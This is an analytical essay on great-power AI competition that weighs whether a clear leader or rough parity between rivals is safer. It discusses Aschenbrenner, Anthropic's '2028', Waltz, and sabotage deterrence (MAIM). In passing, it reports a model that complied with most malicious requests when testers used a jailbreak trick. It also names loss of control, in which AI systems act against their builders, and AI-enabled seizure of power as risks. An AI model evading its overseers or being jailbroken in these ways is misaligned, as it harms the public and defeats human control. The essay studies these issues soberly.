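# Great-power competition in AI and international security: would a clear leader make the world safer?

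## What the competition is and what counts as security risk

Great-power competition in AI is the effort of the United States, China and Russia to gain more military, economic and political strength from AI than their rivals do, and to keep those rivals from catching up. *The AI Technology Race and Great Power Rivalry*, a paper from the Abu Dhabi research institute TRENDS, defines great-power rivalry as a race between two or more states for supremacy in the international system. In such a race, a technology can become important far beyond its commercial value, as the atomic bomb did in the 1940s. Many officials now expect the same of AI. Analysts disagree about which outcome would carry the least risk of war and catastrophe.

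### How AI became an object of rivalry

China's State Council, the country's cabinet, released its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan on 20 July 2017. The planners described AI as "a new focus of international competition" (DigiChina, *Full Translation*, 2017). They aimed for China to keep pace with the most advanced countries by 2020, lead the world in some AI technologies by 2025, and be the world's primary centre of AI innovation by 2030, with a core industry worth more than a trillion yuan. They acknowledged weaknesses, including in high-end chips, core algorithms and top talent. Most of the document concerns the economy and public services, but the planners also wanted military and civilian research to benefit each other and AI to remain "safe, reliable, and controllable".

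Six weeks later Vladimir Putin told Russian schoolchildren that whoever leads in AI "will become the ruler of the world". People still quote the line as a statement of ambition, but in the same talk Putin also said that it would be "strongly undesirable" for anyone to win a monopoly, and promised that if Russia led, it would share its know-how with everyone (Meyer, 2017, *Vladimir Putin Says Whoever Leads in Artificial Intelligence Will Rule the World*). Horowitz's *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018) credits the "ruler of the world" remark with moving AI from the laboratories to the forefront of international politics.

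American officials at first spoke of keeping a lead in AI, but by July 2025 they spoke of winning. An executive order of February 2019 had "maintaining American leadership" in its title. The second Trump administration named its policy "Winning the Race", and Ford (2025), in *White House Releases Artificial Intelligence Action Plan*, noted that it treated AI dominance as a foundation of national security. The government's page for the *AI Action Plan* opens with the claim that the country is "in a race to achieve global dominance", and The Hill reported that the officials who introduced the plan compared it to the space race. When a reporter asked Trump in September 2026 whether the industry should slow down, he said that the United States was ahead of China and that he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins" (ABC News, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*,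 2026).

### Where the three states stand

The United States leads in frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and in compute, the chips and data centres that train and run them. Private companies do most of the building. Segal, in *The AI Balance of Power*, compares about $3.3 billion of federal spending on non-defence AI research in fiscal year 2025 with more than $109 billion of American private investment in 2024. The lead therefore belongs to Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and the US government can use it only to the extent that they cooperate or it can compel them.

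China's best models trail America's by some months. Western experts usually put the gap at around six, according to Volz and Metz (2026), in *In A.I. Race, U.S. Models Have the Edge*. China has an unusually broad field of developers. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts dozens of them against three American champions. China also seems strong at using AI in factories and robots. CTB with Zhou Zhou (2026), in the newsletter *US Think Tank Surveyed 1,181 Chinese and US Firms*, took the survey as impressive evidence for China's AI in the physical world, though a newsletter's opinion is weak support. Segal adds that the Communist Party sets the long-term direction for Chinese technology firms, even where their interests and the state's diverge.

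Russia is far behind both in frontier models. In October 2019, Putin issued a decree approving a national AI strategy running to 2030 (translated in CSET's *Decree of the President of the Russian Federation*, 2019), but no Russian company competes at the frontier. Russia still matters to international security because it has one of the world's two largest nuclear arsenals and has used AI in its war against Ukraine.

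### Two competitions under one name

People often use "the AI race" to mean different races. One is over the military uses of narrow AI, systems built for a single kind of task, such as identifying a vehicle in a drone's video or guiding a munition in its last seconds. In a policy brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Imbrie and Kania doubt that even this race should be called an "arms race", because machine learning is a set of techniques that make military capabilities possible rather than a weapon itself.

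A state can do well in that competition with modest models if its armed forces are good at adopting them. Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, compared having AI that a military can't adopt to being offered a feast with your jaw wired shut. His comment is reported in *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), an OpenAI paper based partly on interviews with national security leaders.

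The other competition is over frontier AI and what it might become. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as a competent human. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than any human in nearly every field. Some people think the first state to build such a system could gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that it could impose its will on every rival. Few people claim that better targeting software could give a state a comparable advantage.

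Frontier models could upset military balances without anyone building an AI weapon. Pruet and colleagues imagine that by 2030 AI makes undersea sensing advance ten times faster, so that the decade to 2040 brings a century's worth of progress. Navies design missile submarines to stay hidden for decades, and several nuclear states rely on them for second-strike capability, the ability to answer a nuclear attack with weapons that survive it. If a general research tool made these submarines easy to find, that capability would weaken.

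The boundary between the two competitions is blurring as general models take over specialised jobs. Segal mentions that Anthropic's Claude was supporting US military operations in Iran even while the company and the Pentagon were in open dispute. The distinction still helps explain the news, though. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, said in an interview that Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2026 that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). That agreement concerns military use, and Bessent also said that American labs needed to keep their technological lead, so the contest over frontier models continues.

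American officials have made the terminology confusing. Trump signed an order on 29 September 2026 to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" (The White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026), but some agencies still use the old term (Giella, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, 2026). When Bessent speaks of "SI", he means AI of any kind. Superintelligence in the older sense is still hypothetical.

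### Anarchy, the security dilemma and polarity

Scholars of international relations start from anarchy, meaning the absence of any government above states rather than chaos. A state has no police to call if it is attacked, and no court that can reliably force other states to keep their agreements. Each state must therefore look after its own safety and guess what the others intend.

This leads to the security dilemma, in which steps that one state takes for its own safety make others less safe. They respond in kind, and everyone may end up worse off even though no one wanted a fight. The political scientist Robert Jervis argued in 1978 that the dilemma is worst when attacking is easier than defending and when weapons for attack look the same as weapons for defence. Frontier AI comes close to meeting the second condition. A data centre full of chips looks the same from outside whether the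 model inside designs medicines or searches for flaws in a rival's power grid, and a model that finds flaws can help engineers repair them or intruders exploit them.

Officials' statements already show this pattern. Bessent calls the American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers use in cyberspace. China's state security minister, Chen Yixin, has named Claude and OpenAI's GPT as examples of how AI could help turn software vulnerabilities into weapons, according to ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026). Chinese leaders also want faster development and technological self-reliance. Each government can describe its own effort as protection. The dilemma may not explain the whole rivalry, however, because if a state does want dominance, its rival's fear is not just a misunderstanding.

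Polarity is the number of states that are far more powerful than the rest. A unipolar system has one such state, and many scholars describe the years after the Soviet collapse in 1991 this way. A bipolar system has two, as in the Cold War, and a multipolar system has three or more, as in Europe before 1914. Segal calls today's AI world bipolar, though the two poles are far from equal. By Segal's figures, the United States had about 75 per cent of the world's GPU cluster performance in May 2025 and China had about 15 per cent. Polarity in AI also differs from polarity in general. Russia barely appears in Segal's count but is still one of the two largest nuclear powers.

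For the question of who leads, the size of the gap between states matters more than the number of major powers. A clear AI leader is a state whose advantage is large, lasting and recognised by its rivals. Leadership is contested when no state has such an advantage or when rivals disagree about who does. Rough parity is contested leadership in which the rivals know they are close to equal. Recognition matters because governments act on what they believe about their relative strength. Two rivals that each think they are ahead may both stand firm in a crisis that neither would risk if it knew the other's strength.

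### Four kinds of risk

Pruet and colleagues note that no single definition of international security is generally accepted, and they use the term broadly for whatever maintains peace and stability among states. That definition doesn't settle how to judge a peace in which one state dictates terms to all the others, and anyone who counts only wars will tend to rate such a world too highly. It is better to divide international security risk into four dangers and consider how likely each one is and how bad it would be.

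Deliberate war is the most familiar security risk. A government chooses to fight because it expects to gain from war or thinks waiting would be worse. AI could encourage that choice by giving one side hope of an easy victory. Experts interviewed by Pruet and colleagues worried about "riskless warfare", in which a leader sends machines to fight and faces few consequences at home. AI could also frighten a state that is falling behind into preventive war, which means attacking now because it expects to be weaker later.

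Inadvertent escalation happens when a conflict grows beyond what either side intended, through error, misreading or speed. Imbrie and Kania warn that AI systems from different countries could interact in ways their makers did not foresee, and that military powers may rush out unreliable systems to gain an edge. Governments have taken limited steps to address this risk. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications, as CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported.

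A state with a large enough advantage could coerce others without fighting, using threats to extract territory, trade terms or political obedience. The victim might give way because resistance looked hopeless. How much this worries people depends heavily on who they imagine in the lead. Several of the experts whom Pruet and colleagues interviewed feared an authoritarian government with powerful AI and no democratic check on it. Officials in Beijing are presumably just as worried about American dominance.

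The last danger is loss of control over AI, in which advanced systems act against their builders' wishes and nobody can stop or reverse it. This would be a catastrophe even in a world with one country. It counts as an international security risk to the extent that rivalry makes it more likely, for instance when a government or company skips tests because a competitor is close behind.

The four risks do not rise and fall together. A state with an overwhelming lead might make deliberate war rarer, because no rival would expect to win, but that lead might also remove the only thing that stopped it from coercing others. Two equal rivals can check each other's demands, yet each may feel too pressed to spend a year testing a new model. An arrangement that makes wars less likely may also make them more severe. Anyone who calls an arrangement safer therefore needs to specify which risk it reduces.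 Two analysts who agree on every fact can still disagree about which arrangement is safer if one fears subjugation most and the other fears an accident.

### Holding a lead and racing for one

Much of the argument over AI leadership conflates two questions. The first is whether the world is safer when one state already has a clear lead than when leadership is contested. The second is how much danger states create by trying to win that lead. A clear lead could be the safest condition once it exists and still be a bad goal, because pursuing it could be too dangerous.

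A hypothetical example shows how the safer option can depend on the period over which risk is counted. In this example, the race to a clear lead carries a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe, and the risk afterwards falls to 0.1 per cent a year. Rough parity needs no race but carries a risk of 0.5 per cent a year for as long as it lasts. Over 20 years, the total risk is about 12 per cent on the path to leadership and between 9 and 10 per cent under parity. Over 50 years, the figures are about 14 and 22 per cent, with leadership becoming the safer option after roughly 26 years. Nobody knows the true values. The calculation also makes both options look safer than they may be, since it assumes that the racer wins and keeps the lead, and that parity lasts without effort, when in practice the weaker state has to compete hard to maintain it.

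The question is whether international security risk over the coming decades would be lower with a clear AI leader than with contested leadership, and whether the answer changes when we include the risks of establishing that leader.

Those who favour a clear leader argue that rivals will not challenge a state they cannot beat, and that only a state with a comfortable lead can take the time to be careful. Trump put this view bluntly when he suggested that winning would itself help with AI's risks. Those who favour rough parity argue that no state can safely be trusted with power that others cannot counter, and that near-equals restrain each other. Putin's warning about monopoly is close to this view, though it also suited his interests as the leader of a trailing state. A third group argues that the race is the main danger whoever leads, because competitors under pressure deploy systems they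 do not understand and see each other's haste as a threat.

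## The case that a clear AI leader makes the world safer

The case for a clear AI leader combines an old theory about war with a newer argument about AI safety. The two rest on different evidence, and one can accept either without the other.

### Why a recognised gap might prevent war

Suppose two states dispute something worth 100 points, and a war would cost each of them 10. If both think State A has a 70 per cent chance of winning, A expects 60 points from fighting and State B expects 20. Any settlement that gives A between 60 and 80 points is better than war for both. Now suppose each state thinks it has a 70 per cent chance of winning. At least one of them is wrong, but each expects 60 points from fighting. They fight because no division of 100 points gives both of them 60.

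A clear lead makes this kind of war less likely because a huge gap is hard to misread. But evenly matched states could also settle if both agreed that the odds were even, with each taking between 40 and 60 points. The case for a clear leader therefore depends on the assumption that governments misjudge small gaps more often than large ones. That seems plausible for AI, where the best models may be secret and nobody knows how much they would matter in a major war.

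Scholars of international relations have a related theory about the very largest wars. Gilpin (1988), in *The Theory of Hegemonic War*, traced it to Thucydides, the Greek historian of the fifth-century BC war between Athens and Sparta. A hegemon is a state strong enough to organise the international system around its own interests. In Gilpin's account, a stable system has "an unequivocal hierarchy of power" and an unchallenged hegemon. The system becomes unstable when economic or technological change lets a second state grow faster. Allies gather around each of the two states, and a minor crisis can then start a war over which of them leads.

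In Greece, the technologies were ships and city walls, which reduced the value of Sparta's army. The Spartans came to believe that waiting favored Athens, and after that they were deciding only when to fight. Gilpin adds that Athenian power may already have peaked by then, but the Spartans still acted on their belief.

The political scientist A. F. K. Organski built a modern version called power transition theory, and developed it with Jacek Kugler in *The War Ledger* (1980). They argued that war is most likely when a challenger draws level with the dominant state and is dissatisfied with the existing order. A satisfied challenger has much less reason to fight. *Parity and War*, a later volume that tests and extends these ideas, states the core claim that peace lasts while a preponderant nation supports the status quo. Balance-of-power theory holds roughly the opposite, that equality between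 rivals keeps the peace.

The boldest statement of this case is Wohlforth's (1999) *The Stability of a Unipolar World*, which argued that the one-superpower world left by the Soviet collapse was both durable and peaceful. Many commentators had expected it to be short-lived and violent. Wohlforth argued that the United States was so far ahead that no other state could compete for first place, which removed the kind of rivalry that had led to the biggest wars. The leader also had the means and a reason to manage other states' security quarrels. Wohlforth thought the main threat to this arrangement was that the United States might withdraw from it. Brooks and Wohlforth, in *American Primacy in Perspective*, later described the period's defining feature as the absence of any great power "capable of sustaining a focused rivalry" with the United States.

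Applying these theories to AI raises two problems. The theories are about power as a whole, including armies, economies and alliances, and AI is only one part of that. Also, an American lead in AI would reinforce the existing hierarchy, while a Chinese lead of the same size would upset it, much as the Athenian fleet upset the Greek one. Gilpin's theory therefore gives no reason to expect both leads to be equally safe.

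The other problem is that Gilpin described a cycle in which rivals eventually overtake every hegemon, often because of new technology, so a clear lead may only postpone the dangerous period. Gilpin also called the theory limited and incomplete. It cannot predict who will start a war or when, and most wars have come from escalation and distrust rather than a shift in the hierarchy. The statistical record of preponderance and war is a better test than the Greek example.

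### Time to be careful

The safety argument was already prominent in 2024. *Situational Awareness* (Aschenbrenner, 2024), a widely read essay by a former OpenAI researcher, predicted an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems would take over AI research and make many years of progress within months. Developers might then need to pause for six months to check that they could still control their systems, or move a large share of their compute to alignment, the work of making AI do what people intend.

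A leading country's ability to pause for safety without falling behind depends on the size of its lead. A six-month pause would use up a quarter of a two-year lead, but would put a country with a two-month lead behind its rival. Aschenbrenner described using part of a lead this way as being able to "cash in" some of it, and expected a country only two months ahead to race on without any margin for safety.

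Aschenbrenner thought a close race would also be militarily unstable because both sides would keep inventing weapons that upset deterrence. He thought a lead of a year or more might be as decisive as the American technological advantage in the 1991 Gulf War, when the US-led coalition destroyed over 3,000 Iraqi tanks and lost 31. A lead in superintelligence, in his view, could even let its holder disable a rival's nuclear forces.

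Aschenbrenner's essay contains some of the best evidence against its own plan. He wrote that no AI company had shown much willingness to make major sacrifices for safety. A lead makes it easier to be cautious, but the leader still has to choose caution. He also expected strong incentives for a first strike while the race was undecided, since a trailing state might attack data centres before its rival gained a permanent lead. He therefore argues that having a lead would make the world safer, but accepts that the period before it would be extremely dangerous.

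A national lead also doesn't give any one company a lead. If the United States were two years ahead of China, its own developers could still be within two weeks of each other and have the same reasons to hurry. Aschenbrenner's solution was a government project in which the leading labs would more or less merge. That would remove the domestic race, but it would put the most powerful technology in the country under a single chain of command.

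Aschenbrenner's forecasts have a mixed record. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a later review, rates them as more convincing on computing and energy than on politics, where commercial deals and looser export controls went against the security response he had expected. This matters because the weakest step in the argument for a clear leader is also political, since it requires a government to win a large advantage and then deliberately give some of it up.

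### Anthropic's two scenarios

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the most detailed recent version of the case, *2028*, in May 2026. The company expects transformative AI by 2028 and wants the United States and its allies to secure a lead of 12 to 24 months in frontier capabilities before then. *2028* describes two scenarios.

In the first scenario, the United States closes the gaps in its controls on chips and chipmaking equipment. It also acts against distillation attacks, in which developers use fake accounts to collect a rival model's answers and train their own model on them. By 2028, American models are one to two years ahead of China's, and the lead is growing. Democracies use the time to write the rules for frontier AI and repair weaknesses in their computer networks. Anthropic calls the resulting American advantage "a powerful deterrent to aggression". It also expects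 the lead to draw more countries to the American side, where they would buy American technology and widen the lead further.

In the second scenario, the gaps stay open and Chinese models are only a few months behind American ones, but China puts its models to use faster in its economy and armed forces. Its hackers gain further access to critical infrastructure in the United States and most other countries. Chinese companies sell cheap, good-enough AI across much of the developing world, and Beijing gains influence there.

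Anthropic's introduction to the paper, which talks of Chinese firms "even overtaking America", is more dramatic than the scenario itself, which is closer to the present. In May, Anthropic estimated that American models were at least several months ahead, which isn't far from the gap it warns about for 2028. If a gap of that size is destabilising, the world may already be living with it. Anthropic would presumably answer that a gap of a few months matters more as AI progress speeds up.

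Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic gave to selected partners in April 2026, is a good example of how a short lead can help defenders. It could find flaws in software and link them into an attack without human help. With access to it, the makers of the Firefox browser fixed more security bugs in a month than in all of 2025. Anthropic argues that if a Chinese developer had built such a model first, the Chinese Communist Party would have had first use of it against American infrastructure. Chinese officials could make the same argument with the countries reversed.

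Anthropic warns that in a neck-and-neck race, American and Chinese companies would feel pressure to release models without proper safety checks, and governments would hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. The supporting evidence is mostly about how careful Chinese developers are. Only 3 of 13 leading Chinese labs had published any safety evaluations as of 2025. A US government testing centre found that one DeepSeek model complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common trick for getting round safeguards, compared with 8 per cent for American models.

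Those figures are a reason to worry about who leads. They are much weaker evidence that the size of the gap matters, because American labs were in the same close race and still did better. Anthropic would need to compare the same developers under more and less competitive pressure to show that a close race makes them careless.

Anthropic supports talks with Chinese experts on AI safety and says they are most likely to be productive when the United States has a large advantage in capabilities. It gives little reason for this beyond the influence that a lead brings. A government that is far behind might instead refuse limits that would keep it there. Washington and Beijing reached modest agreements in the autumn of 2026 without the United States having as large a lead as Anthropic wants.

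All of the policies Anthropic recommends would also help its business. Tighter chip controls hold back its Chinese competitors, action against distillation protects its product, and government support for exports enlarges its market. This doesn't make the argument wrong, and Anthropic might well hold the same views without a financial interest. But it had good commercial reason to publish such an argument whether or not a lead makes the world safer, so Anthropic's belief in the argument is weak evidence for it.

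Anthropic and Aschenbrenner also want different kinds of lead. Aschenbrenner wanted one that would give a country time to be cautious, and a country that used all of that time would no longer be ahead. In Anthropic's preferred future, the lead is still growing in 2028, several American labs are still competing at the frontier, and none of them has promised to slow down.

### Setting rules and enforcing them

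A leader can also offer weaker states a bargain. Aschenbrenner proposed that once the United States was clearly going to win, it should promise China and other rivals not to interfere in their affairs and to share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence. In return, they would accept safety rules and limits on who could build such systems. Rivals who knew they couldn't win would have no better option. He thought a treaty between near-equals would collapse, because whoever broke it first could gain a decisive strategic advantage.

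Leading powers have set international rules before. Gilpin credits British naval power with keeping world trade on market principles after 1815. Aschenbrenner's preferred example is the nuclear non-proliferation regime, in which countries got help with civilian nuclear power in exchange for giving up nuclear weapons. He says the regime ultimately rests on American military power.

The nuclear example fits his argument badly. The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968, when the Soviets were approaching nuclear parity. Two rivals agreed to try to stop nuclear weapons from spreading to other countries, which supports joint management more than it supports a single leader. And in 1998, when American power was near its peak, the United States could not stop India and Pakistan from testing nuclear weapons.

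Weaker states may not want a leader's rules. Brooks and Wohlforth urged the United States to use its power to reshape international institutions. In the special issue "World Out of Balance" (2011) of the *Cambridge Review of International Affairs*, a critic replied that a world with one dominant power gives other states few incentives to cooperate with such a project. AI rules might be easier to enforce than most if the leader controlled the chip supply, since it could cut off anyone who broke the rules. But this would be coercion, and the states subject to it might not consider themselves safer.

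### Three versions of the thesis

People who say that the world needs a clear AI leader can mean quite different things.

Some proponents argue that any clear leader would make the world safer. This version is closest to power transition theory, since a recognised gap should discourage challengers whoever leads. A Chinese strategist could accept this argument and conclude that China should lead. Few people in the public debate defend it for AI, perhaps because it would commit them to preferring a dominant rival to an equal one.

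Others argue that only a democratic leader would make the world safer. They include Anthropic and the American officials who present the US lead as a defence against dangerous Chinese models. Anthropic argues that authoritarian rule has always depended on human enforcers, who are expensive and might refuse orders, and that AI could replace them. On this view, parity is dangerous and a Chinese lead is worse. But the claim that democracies use power more safely abroad needs separate evidence. In Thucydides' history, democratic Athens was expansionist, while Sparta, which kept slaves and feared their revolt, was cautious.

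The last group wants a temporary lead to allow time for safety research or an agreement. This is the most modest version of the case and the easiest to reconcile with doubts about American dominance, but its supporters still have to explain what happens when the lead ends. The lead will have been worth having if the research has succeeded and everyone can use the results; otherwise, the rivals will be evenly matched again, with much more powerful systems.

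Aschenbrenner combined the last two versions. He distrusted dictators with superintelligence, and wanted a healthy lead to make room for alignment work. He preferred democracies because they have ways of correcting their mistakes, not because he knew their values to be right. He feared that superintelligence could let a ruler permanently abolish those ways of correcting mistakes.

### Security for the leader and for everyone else

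The main objection to a clear leader follows from the bargaining example. Suppose everyone agrees that State A has a 95 per cent chance of winning a war. State B then expects to gain 5 points from the war and lose 10 points by fighting it, so it would rather surrender the whole prize. State A takes everything without a war. This is a success if security means the absence of war between great powers, but State B has lost what it would have fought for with better odds.

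A clear gap in power doesn't always prevent fighting, either. In 416 BC, Athens ordered the small island of Melos to submit. The Melians knew they were weak but refused, hoping that Sparta would rescue them. The Athenians besieged the island, killed the men and enslaved the women and children. *Unrest Assured* (Monteiro, 2011) argues that a unipolar world is not peaceful because the dominant state keeps getting into wars with weaker ones. Wohlforth had already named American withdrawal as the main threat to the unipolar order, so even on his account peace depends on the leader's choices as well as its strength.

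Other states may have little power to influence that choice. In *World Out of Balance*, Brooks and Wohlforth say they set out to write a paper showing that the main theories of international relations implied strong outside constraints on American power. They abandoned it because the theories didn't have those implications, or because there was little evidence for them. This is reassuring to people who trust the leader, because challengers can't easily disturb the peace, but for everyone else the weak constraints are the problem.

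Leading states also tend to think well of themselves. The political scientist Samuel Huntington described American officials in the 1990s praising their country as a benevolent hegemon and lecturing other countries on its principles. He pointed out that the United States still needed other major countries to deal with any global issue. A state with superintelligence might not need their help, and would then have one less reason to listen to them.

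The danger extends to the leader's own citizens. Aschenbrenner warned that a dictator with an obedient robot army and police force would never have to fear a coup or a popular revolt. An elected leader who controlled the same forces could also use them to stay in power, and Aschenbrenner acknowledged that anyone would find the temptation hard to resist.

Private companies pose a similar risk. Segal writes that a lab with superintelligence could use cyberattacks, political influence or new weapons to seize power. He also describes the Pentagon labelling Anthropic a supply chain risk after the two disagreed over surveillance and autonomous weapons, apparently to punish the company and intimidate others. For now, an American developer can refuse its government's demands, though the government may retaliate. The government project that Aschenbrenner wanted would probably remove even that limited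 check on government power.

Defenders of a clear leader reply that the United States has usually led through alliances, and that its partners have real influence over it. The AI supply chain gives this argument some support. By Anthropic's account, the American advantage in chips depends on companies in Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and the Netherlands as well as the United States. The leader is really a coalition, and several of its members could seriously damage the lead by withdrawing. A leader also has selfish reasons for restraint, because partners it bullies will look for alternatives. Sharing the benefits of AI would give even rivals a reason not to upset the arrangement.

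This answers the objection fairly well for allies that make something the leader can't replace. It does less for allies that don't, and very little for China, which would have to rely on a promise of non-interference from a state it could no longer threaten. The promise becomes harder to believe as the lead grows, because the leader would face weaker consequences for breaking it. Aschenbrenner wanted the United States to make the offer once its victory was certain, when Beijing would have the least reason to trust it and the fewest ways to enforce it.

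Alliances don't do much to limit the concentration of power at home. Courts, legislatures and divided control over the AI systems would have to do that. The protection alliances offer abroad could also be temporary, because if superintelligence let the United States design and build its own advanced chips, its allies would lose the leverage that makes American leadership safer for them today.

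## The case that rough parity between rivals is safer

A state has little reason to trust a rival's promise of restraint if it can't punish the rival for breaking it. People who favour rough parity conclude from this that rivals should stay strong enough to check each other.

### Waltz on balancing and on rivalries between two powers

The best-known theory behind this view is neorealism, which holds that wars keep happening because of the structure of the international system rather than the character of leaders or governments. Its founder, the American political scientist Kenneth Waltz, argued in a late Cold War article, *The Origins of War in Neorealist Theory*, that states want security more than power and can have too much power as well as too little. Weakness may tempt an attacker, while great strength may frighten other states into arming themselves and joining forces against the strong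 state, which scholars call balancing. A clear AI leader should therefore expect resistance even if it behaves well, because other governments can't know that the good behaviour will last.

Waltz also thought that two great powers were safer than several. When there are several, an ambitious government can hope that the others won't unite against it, as German leaders hoped before both world wars. With only two, each knows who threatens it and responds quickly to whatever the other does. Neither has to follow its allies into a war. Germany backed Austria-Hungary in 1914 because losing its main ally would have left it alone in the middle of Europe. In 1956 the United States could oppose Britain and France over their attack on Egypt because its security didn't depend on them.

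Rivals that watch each other this closely also tend to overreact. Waltz accepted that they would waste money on arms and might fight limited wars, but he thought this a lesser evil than the miscalculations that lead to great wars. Millions died in the limited wars in Korea and Vietnam, whose people suffered far more than the superpowers did.

Waltz's theory supports a weaker conclusion about AI than many advocates of parity want, because it is about the number of great powers, not exact equality between them. Waltz counted both the United States and the Soviet Union as great powers, even though the United States was much richer throughout the Cold War. Someone could accept the whole theory and not worry about a one-year American lead in AI, as long as China could still resist American demands. The theory is a much better argument against one country gaining a decisive strategic advantage.

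One of Waltz's conditions is also missing today. He thought it helped that the superpowers had few economic ties, since this gave them less to quarrel about. The United States and China trade heavily, and the American lead in chips depends on factories in Taiwan, which Beijing claims.

### What the nuclear analogy supports

African Futures and Innovation's *Why AI rivalry may actually make the world safer*, an article from the Institute for Security Studies in South Africa, applies the argument to AI. It puts the gap between American and Chinese AI at seven months, or a 2.7 per cent difference in model performance, and treats this as parity. It argues that parity may be safer because the only country to use nuclear weapons did so when no other country had them. It adds that the two powers probably need parity before they will agree on rules for AI.

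The history doesn't fully support this argument. The United States had a nuclear monopoly until 1949 but didn't use the bomb again after August 1945, even during the Soviet blockade of Berlin. African Futures and Innovation also cites the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 as a case in which parity prevented nuclear war, although the United States then had several times as many nuclear weapons as the Soviet Union. Nor is the crisis very reassuring about deterrence, since President Kennedy put the odds of disaster at between one in three and even, according to AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* (2025).

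The Soviet Union could deter the United States with a smaller arsenal than its rival's, as long as it could still retaliate after a nuclear attack. Similarly, *Waltzing to Armageddon?*, a critical article in The National Interest, reports Waltz's view that merely having nuclear weapons induces "caution in any state", especially a weak one. The nuclear record is therefore evidence for mutual vulnerability, which can exist between very unequal arsenals. The analogy supports parity in AI only if a state needs near-equal AI to stay secure.

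In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, and found that the comparison can be useful even where it fails, because working out why a nuclear policy would not work for AI is instructive. The comparison fails in at least three ways when applied to the argument for parity.

A rival's AI capability is hard to measure. During the Cold War, satellites could photograph missile silos, and treaties could limit the number of launchers. A government can count a rival's data centres today, but it can't tell from photographs whether the rival has better algorithms.

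AI is also used throughout the economy. A state can hold missiles unused until an emergency, but companies use the same AI models for banking, medicine and software that armed forces might use for planning or hacking. A limit on AI would therefore cost the economy far more than a limit on missiles, and a lead in AI can make a country richer and stronger even when there is no crisis.

No one has agreed on an AI equivalent of assured retaliation, either. If one state used superintelligence to disable another's defences, a model seven months behind the attacker's might not help the victim. The victim's nuclear weapons might still deter such an attack, as long as AI hadn't made them vulnerable. But peace would then depend on nuclear weapons, and parity in AI would matter much less.

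### Deterrence by sabotage

In 2025, Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, proposed a substitute for assured retaliation. They called it mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. They thought that something like it was already emerging and that governments should make it more stable.

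A state that builds superintelligence may be able to dominate all others if it keeps control of the system, and it endangers everyone if it loses control. Either outcome threatens its rivals' survival, so they have a reason to disable the project before it succeeds. Every government can foresee this, so none should make an open bid for dominance.

Sabotage could start small, giving the target a chance to back down. A rival might first spy on the project and secretly corrupt a training run, then launch cyberattacks that destroy hardware, and finally bomb data centres or power stations. Delaney's review of the debate, *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, lists more extreme options, including assassinating leading researchers and setting off nuclear explosions high above the United States to wreck its electronics.

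MAIM would preserve a balance by holding back the leader, so the other countries wouldn't have to catch up. Russia, for example, has no frontier developer but could still sabotage one. Delaney suggests that Russia may have more reason to do so than China because it can't otherwise compete.

The scheme requires countries to leave their most valuable AI projects open to attack. Its supporters want governments to put data centres far from cities, so that a strike would kill fewer people, and to avoid protecting them so heavily that rivals could no longer stop the projects.

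### Whether the threat would work

Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, listed seven features that made nuclear deterrence effective. They judged that MAIM lacks four of them and may lack the other three. Taken together, the critics' objections suggest that it needs:

- visibility, so that each government can tell how close its rivals are;
- attribution, so that a victim of sabotage knows who did it;
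- clear thresholds, so that everyone knows what would provoke an attack;
- feasible sabotage, so that an attack would really stop or seriously delay a project;
- controlled escalation, so that an attack on a data centre doesn't become a general war.

Governments already have trouble seeing how far their rivals' AI has advanced. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold points to the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose R1 model surprised senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations in January 2025. A government that misses a more important advance might not get another chance to respond, and one that misreads harmless activity might attack for no reason. Arnold imagines American officials mistaking a Chinese stockpile of chips for a sign of a rush to superintelligence, when the chips are for a national cloud computing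 service. Each side might also attack first because it fears the other is about to make this mistake.

Hendrycks and his co-authors hoped that the threat of sabotage would persuade rivals to allow inspections. In *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, David Abecassis argues that this is circular, because a government would need the inspections to know when to carry out the threat. Hendrycks and Khoja reply in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) that poor visibility would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. They add that capable states can already see a great deal because security at most AI labs is so lax. They are right that the problem isn't unique to MAIM, but mistakes are more dangerous when a government has committed itself to attacking on suspicion. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*,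 Michael Mazarr of the think tank RAND recalls that he and his colleagues Iskander Rehman and Karl Mueller warned that the result could be "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

The two camps disagree about whether attribution matters. Wildeford and Delaney say it helped make nuclear deterrence work, since a country must know whom to punish. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM works by prevention rather than punishment, so the fear of sabotage can discourage a project even if nobody would learn who was responsible. But they also say that early sabotage can warn a rival that it has crossed a line. That warning only works if the rival knows who sent it, and a government may be unable to tell a foreign attack from a technical fault, or may blame the wrong country.

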